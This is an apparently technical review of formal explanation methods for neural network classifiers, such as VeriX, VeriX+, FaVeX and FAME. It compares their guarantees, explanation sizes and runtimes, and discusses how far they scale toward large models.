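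Wang and colleagues' method, ViTaX, checks whether the network could mistake the input for one chosen class. They argue that users should be able to choose this class because confusing a "stop" sign with a "60 kph" sign is far more dangerous than confusing it with "no passing". ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the chosen class's score, then uses binary search to find the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change within ε without that class overtaking the original one. This took 12 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 700 for VeriX.

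ViTaX guarantees that the pixels it highlights can change, whereas VeriX highlights pixels that must stay fixed. In VeriX's terms, ViTaX's highlighted pixels are irrelevant with respect to the chosen class, and the remaining pixels form a robust explanation against it. So the more pixels ViTaX highlights, the more robust the network is. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat fewer pixels as better and compare ViTaX's average of 121 on MNIST with VeriX's 472, even though the two averages measure opposite things.

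Choosing a specific alternative class is still a good idea, and VeriX could easily do it. The verifier already has to rule out the other classes one by one, so VeriX could check only the one that would be dangerous to predict by mistake. The explanation would usually be smaller, but it would not guarantee that the network won't mistakenly predict one of the others.

### Is a small explanation a good one?

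At a reviewer's suggestion, Wu and colleagues proposed size as a rough proxy for how trustworthy a VeriX explanation is. They argued that explanations from the sensitivity order are smaller and more sensible than those from random orders. But all these explanations have the same guarantee, and "sensible" was their own impression. Fel and colleagues warn that an explanation can make sense to people without reflecting what happens inside the model.

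A better argument for smaller explanations is that they leave more pixels free to vary, but by that standard the best explanation is an empty one, which doesn't show what the decision depends on.

The results on adversarial training suggest that the size of an explanation measures a network's robustness better than it measures the explanation's quality. Adversarial training also trains a network on images altered to fool it. Wu and colleagues found that it reduced the average explanation for correctly classified digits from 177 pixels to 128. They suggest that the network had learned which pixels contain the key information. A simpler reading is that it had become less sensitive to small changes in general, which lets VeriX leave more pixels out of the explanation. The share of correctly classified digits with an empty explanation also rose, from 4% to 52%. The averages exclude these digits,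 and counting them as zero would give about 170 and 61 pixels.

Explanation size can still help flag images unlike those a network was trained on. Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs from GTSRB, after cropping the colour images and converting them to grey. The digits usually had smaller explanations. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit, was 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for GTSRB, better than using the network's confidence. But digits on a black background look very different from photographs, and a check that needs much less computation, such as counting black pixels, might work as well. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use for formal explanations, not to beat the best detectors.

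Wrong predictions also tend to have larger explanations. On the normally trained digit network, explanations averaged 399 pixels for wrong predictions and 177 for correct ones. In the first VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise errors from explanation size and the network's confidence together. It was right 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB. Half the examples were errors, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Errors are much rarer in normal use. If a network makes 60 errors in 1,000 predictions and the classifier is right 82% of the time on both correct and wrong predictions, it would catch about 49 errors and raise about 169 false alarms.

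None of this shows whether the explanations help people. A list of words may be easy to read. In one VeriX+ example, fixing "intelligent" and "movies" is enough to guarantee the verdict on a sentence from a film review. A set of 180 scattered pixels is harder to interpret, especially when another valid explanation may contain none of them. In the 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether size is the right measure of an explanation's quality, and they leave human evaluation to future work.

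## How far the method scales

### The cost of one explanation

VeriX checks every feature once, so an explanation takes roughly the number of features multiplied by the time for one check. For a ReLU network, deciding whether some allowed change alters the prediction is NP-complete. You can easily confirm a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method always finds a counterexample, or rules one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Whether such a method exists is the unsolved P versus NP question. Marabou's tree of cases can double with every added ReLU, but a better algorithm might not need such a tree.

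In 2023, Wu and colleagues measured the average time per explanation at ε = 3% on three kinds of network:

| Network | ReLUs | MNIST | TaxiNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 20 | 161 s | 115 s | 675 s |
| Two hidden layers of 30 neurons | 60 | 616 s | 387 s | 1,830 s |
| Small convolutional network | 20 | 4,957 s | 8,815 s | 12,935 s |

A single proof on the smallest digit network took 0.013 seconds on average, but a digit can require up to 784 × 9 = 7,056 proofs, one for each combination of pixel and rival digit. TaxiNet pictures have almost twice as many pixels as MNIST digits, but they took less time on the fully connected networks, which output a single number and so have no rival classes to rule out.

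The convolutional network has only 20 ReLUs because its two convolutional layers have none. On MNIST it still took 31 times as long as the fully connected network with 20 ReLUs, so the number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of running time. The convolutional layers probably slow the solver down by adding thousands of intermediate values.

VeriX's main comparison with LIME and Anchors used digit and traffic sign networks with 20 ReLUs each. These were about as small as the earlier networks of Ignatiev and colleagues, which had 15 or 20 neurons and which Wu and colleagues call very simple. However, VeriX's networks distinguished ten classes instead of two.

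### Larger networks with an incomplete verifier

To handle larger networks, Wu and colleagues replaced the full search with DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation. An explanation then took 1,841 seconds on a digit network with about 51,000 ReLUs and 8,770 seconds on a traffic sign network with about 106,000. Their table doesn't list the sizes of these explanations, and the times mean little without them, because an explanation that covers nearly the whole image is useless even if it is correct.

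They did measure sizes on the small networks:

| Verifier | MNIST (ε = 5%) | GTSRB (ε = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 357.0 pixels, 854 s |
| DeepPoly | 330.8 pixels, 106 s | 385.2 pixels, 858 s |

On MNIST, DeepPoly took 39% less time than the complete verifier but produced explanations that were 83% larger. They exceeded even the 294.2 pixels that the complete verifier needed with a random traversal order. On GTSRB the sizes were similar, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the much smaller ε. When the pixels can hardly change, the bounds stay tight and a full search is rarely necessary. Bounds also get looser as a network gets deeper, so these results are not very encouraging for large networks.

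### What VeriX+ changes

VeriX+ keeps the complete verifier and uses it more economically. Wu and colleagues made three main changes.

The first change in VeriX+ is a new order for testing pixels. VeriX+ lets each pixel vary on its own by up to ε, uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and tests the pixels with the highest lower bounds first. If brightening a black pixel slightly can lower the score a lot, that pixel now comes near the end instead of near the front, where the deletion order puts it. Loose bounds can make the new order worse, but they do not affect the guarantee.

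The second change is to test pixels in batches, using a form of binary search. VeriX+ checks whether the first half of the pixels can all vary together. If so, it releases them, and otherwise it splits that half and tests each part the same way. It then does the same with the second half. If only the last of 16 pixels is needed, VeriX+ releases pixels 1–8, then 9–12, then 13–14, then 15, and finds that 16 has to stay. This takes 8 checks instead of 16, including the failed checks on larger batches.

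VeriX+ tests pixels in batches but produces the same explanation as testing them one by one, provided the verifier always reaches an answer. If a whole batch can vary safely, each pixel in it would also have passed if tested individually. With 1,024 pixels, the search needs 2 checks if every pixel is irrelevant and 1,535 if every pixel is needed, so it can be slower than the original method when explanations are large.

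The third change is the order in which VeriX+ checks the rival classes. It starts with the class that the network ranks second, after the predicted one. If the prediction can change, it will probably change to one of the top-ranked rivals, so the verifier finds a counterexample sooner and can skip the remaining classes. This order saves no time when the pixel is irrelevant, because the verifier must then rule out every rival class.

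The table compares VeriX with the version of VeriX+ that uses all three changes. ε was 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets, and the averages exclude images with an empty explanation.

| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 92 | 179.5 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 439 | 100.8 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 615 | 333.6 | 150 |
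| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,898 | 355.8 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 438 | 465.8 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617 | 553.5 | 371 |

Most of the tenfold speed-up on the convolutional MNIST network came from the binary search. Testing the most likely rivals first cut the time from 439 to 399 seconds, and adding the binary search cut it to 46. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the binary search only cut the time from 358 to 292 seconds, probably because more than half the pixels belonged to the explanation and large batches rarely passed.

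The new order made explanations about 37% smaller on GTSRB but only about 5% smaller on MNIST. Wu and colleagues speculate that the original MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but they did not compute the smallest explanations to check.

VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older algorithm that tries to release either half of a batch and so changes the order as it goes. When used with the new order, QuickXplain made almost no difference to the size of the explanations and took somewhat longer.

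### Results on transformers

Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX+ to two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One estimated an aircraft's position from TaxiNet pictures, and the other classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Both output a single number, so there were no rival classes to put in order.

On TaxiNet, with ε at 1%, the average explanation shrank from 150 pixels to 91, and the time fell from 749 seconds to 378. On IMDB, the average explanation shrank from 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 15, and the time fell from 161 seconds to 37.

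The IMDB figures cover only reviews longer than 500 tokens whose explanations had fewer than 50 tokens. Wu and colleagues chose the first limit to focus on harder problems and the second to focus on meaningful explanations, but the second also guarantees a short average. The figures therefore show that some long reviews have very short explanations, not how long a typical explanation is. The allowed changes were also small, with ε set to 0.05 in Euclidean distance between the vectors that represent the words, and such a change need not correspond to replacing one word with another.

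### FaVeX: an outside test

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban developed a faster algorithm called FaVeX and used it to compare traversal orders, with a different verifier that runs on graphics processors. On networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the average explanation sizes were:

| Traversal order | MNIST (ε = 20%) | GTSRB (ε = 10%) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94 | 852 | 311 |
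| VeriX+ | 77 | 290 | 223 |
| FaVeX (better of two versions) | 83 | 287 | 204 |

The order in which VeriX originally checked pixels left 83% of the traffic sign in the explanation. About two thirds of those pixels were included only because the order was bad. The VeriX+ order did nearly as well as FaVeX's on GTSRB and better than FaVeX's on MNIST.

FaVeX ranks pixels by the predicted class's lead over the next-highest class, whereas VeriX+ uses only the predicted class's own score. If brightening a pixel lowers every class's score equally, the prediction doesn't change, but VeriX+ would still treat the pixel as sensitive. FaVeX's ranking is closer to what the verifier has to prove, although the advantage was small in these results.

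FaVeX's larger contribution is speed. On the same GTSRB network, the binary search took 477 seconds per image. De Palma and colleagues then added three techniques:

- Reusing the verifier's case splits from the previous check cut the time to 275 seconds.
- Starting each search for a counterexample from the previous search's best attempt, and varying only the newly released pixels, cut it to 55.
- Abandoning the binary search once a single pixel fails cut it to 30.

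These gains did not carry over fully to large networks. De Palma and colleagues tested a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, allowing 60 seconds per check. A standard explanation took an average of four hours for an MNIST digit and seven hours for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The verifier found no counterfactuals, so every pixel in the explanation was there because the verifier had reached no answer for it. These averages cover only three images per dataset. The network had also been trained to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of this size would probably be harder.

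### Separating needed pixels from unresolved ones

To make explanations of such networks more informative, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban divide the features into three groups. A feature is invariant if the verifier has proved it irrelevant, counterfactual if the verifier has found a counterexample for it, and unknown if the verifier has reached no answer. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features.

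VeriX fixes a feature at its original value after a timeout. The new method leaves it free during all later checks. This gives the verifier more ways to change the prediction, so it finds counterexamples more easily. A counterexample also ends a check early, whereas an unresolved check can continue until the time limit. On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, the results were:

| Dataset and method | Counterfactual pixels | Unknown pixels | Seconds |
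|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0 | 452 | 14,318 |
| MNIST, three groups | 207 | 249 | 4,447 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0 | 731 | 25,487 |
| CIFAR-10, three groups | 467 | 266 | 6,533 |

The new method's explanations are about the same size as VeriX's, and fixing all their pixels still guarantees the prediction. However, the method no longer proves that the counterfactual pixels are necessary. In VeriX, restoring the one explanation pixel that a counterfactual changes restores the prediction. With the new method, the counterfactual may also change unknown pixels, so restoring that one pixel may not restore the prediction.

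In the standard run on the breast cancer network described earlier, the verifier timed out on feature 7 and then proved feature 8 irrelevant. In the new run, feature 7 stayed free, and the verifier found a counterexample when it tested feature 8. Feature 8 therefore joined the explanation, even though the standard run had shown that the guarantee holds without it. De Palma and colleagues' definition requires that the verifier be unable to prove any further feature irrelevant, so their own example contradicts their theorem that FaVeX always satisfies the definition.

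They also describe counterfactual features as more important to the prediction than unknown ones, but the reverse can be true. For example, the verifier might time out on c when explaining the earlier toy score, 0.4a + 0.6b + 1.0c − 1.4, with ε = 0.5 and the order c, a, b. With c still free, lowering either a or b changes the answer, so both become counterfactual features and c remains unknown. Yet fixing c alone guarantees the answer, and a standard run with the same timeout would have returned {c}. The three groups are a useful record of what the verifier found, but they do not rank the features by importance.

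### Simplifying the network

A verifier can also work on a simplified version of the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) merges neurons that behave similarly. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range stays above all the others, the explanation also holds for the original network.

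If the ranges overlap, the overlap may come from the merging, so the method looks for a counterexample and runs it on the original network. If the prediction changes there, the feature belongs in the explanation. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In a toy example with three hidden neurons, merging all three gives overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59 for the two classes. Merging only two of them gives separate ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that fixing one particular feature is enough to keep the prediction the same.

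This approach reaches the same explanation as testing features one by one on the full network, but in less time. It cut the average from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs in GTSRB, it cut the average from 23,504 seconds to 10,235, which is still almost three hours per image. Users who stop early also get smaller explanations. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the average explanation was down to 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method.

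FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, replaces the network with linear bounds. For each rival class, bound propagation gives a limit on how much each pixel could help that class overtake the predicted one. FAME can safely release a group of pixels if their combined contributions are smaller than the predicted class's lead over every rival. At each step, it picks the pixel that uses the smallest share of the lead over the rival it helps most. It then recomputes the bounds, which tighten because fewer combinations of pixels remain, and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels with bound propagation.

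| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME's explanations were smaller on three of the four networks, even though FAME does not guarantee that they are minimal. This can happen because a minimal explanation can be far from the smallest one. Boumazouza and colleagues also ran VeriX+ on FAME's explanations to make them minimal. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the combined method took 138 seconds and proved minimality without changing the average size.

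FAME removes the need to choose a traversal order in advance, which Boumazouza and colleagues describe as eliminating the order. But greedily picking a pixel at each step still creates an order, and a different rule could produce a different explanation. They also report the first formal explanations for ResNet-2B, a deeper type of network trained on CIFAR-10, but note that the bounds get looser with depth.

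### An easier kind of network

In a neural additive model, each feature goes through its own small network, and the model adds up the outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, a verifier can find the most that each feature could separately lower the score within ε. Because the features do not interact, the worst case for a group is the sum of these losses. Releasing the features with the smallest losses first therefore gives the smallest explanation, as it does with a linear score.

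With more than two classes, omitting a feature may be harmless against one competing class but harmful against another, so finding the smallest explanation becomes harder. Finding a minimal one remains easy, because each check only adds up known losses. However, an additive model cannot learn that the meaning of one feature depends on another. That may be acceptable for a table of medical measurements, but recognising an object in a photograph depends on how the pixels fit together.

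### The limit at large language models

The largest ordinary networks in these results are still much smaller than the models in wide use. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report times of around an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters that were trained to be easy to verify. The VeriX+ transformers process text, but the one for film reviews only chooses between two answers. Wu and colleagues say that their method does not yet scale to today's large models, including large language models.
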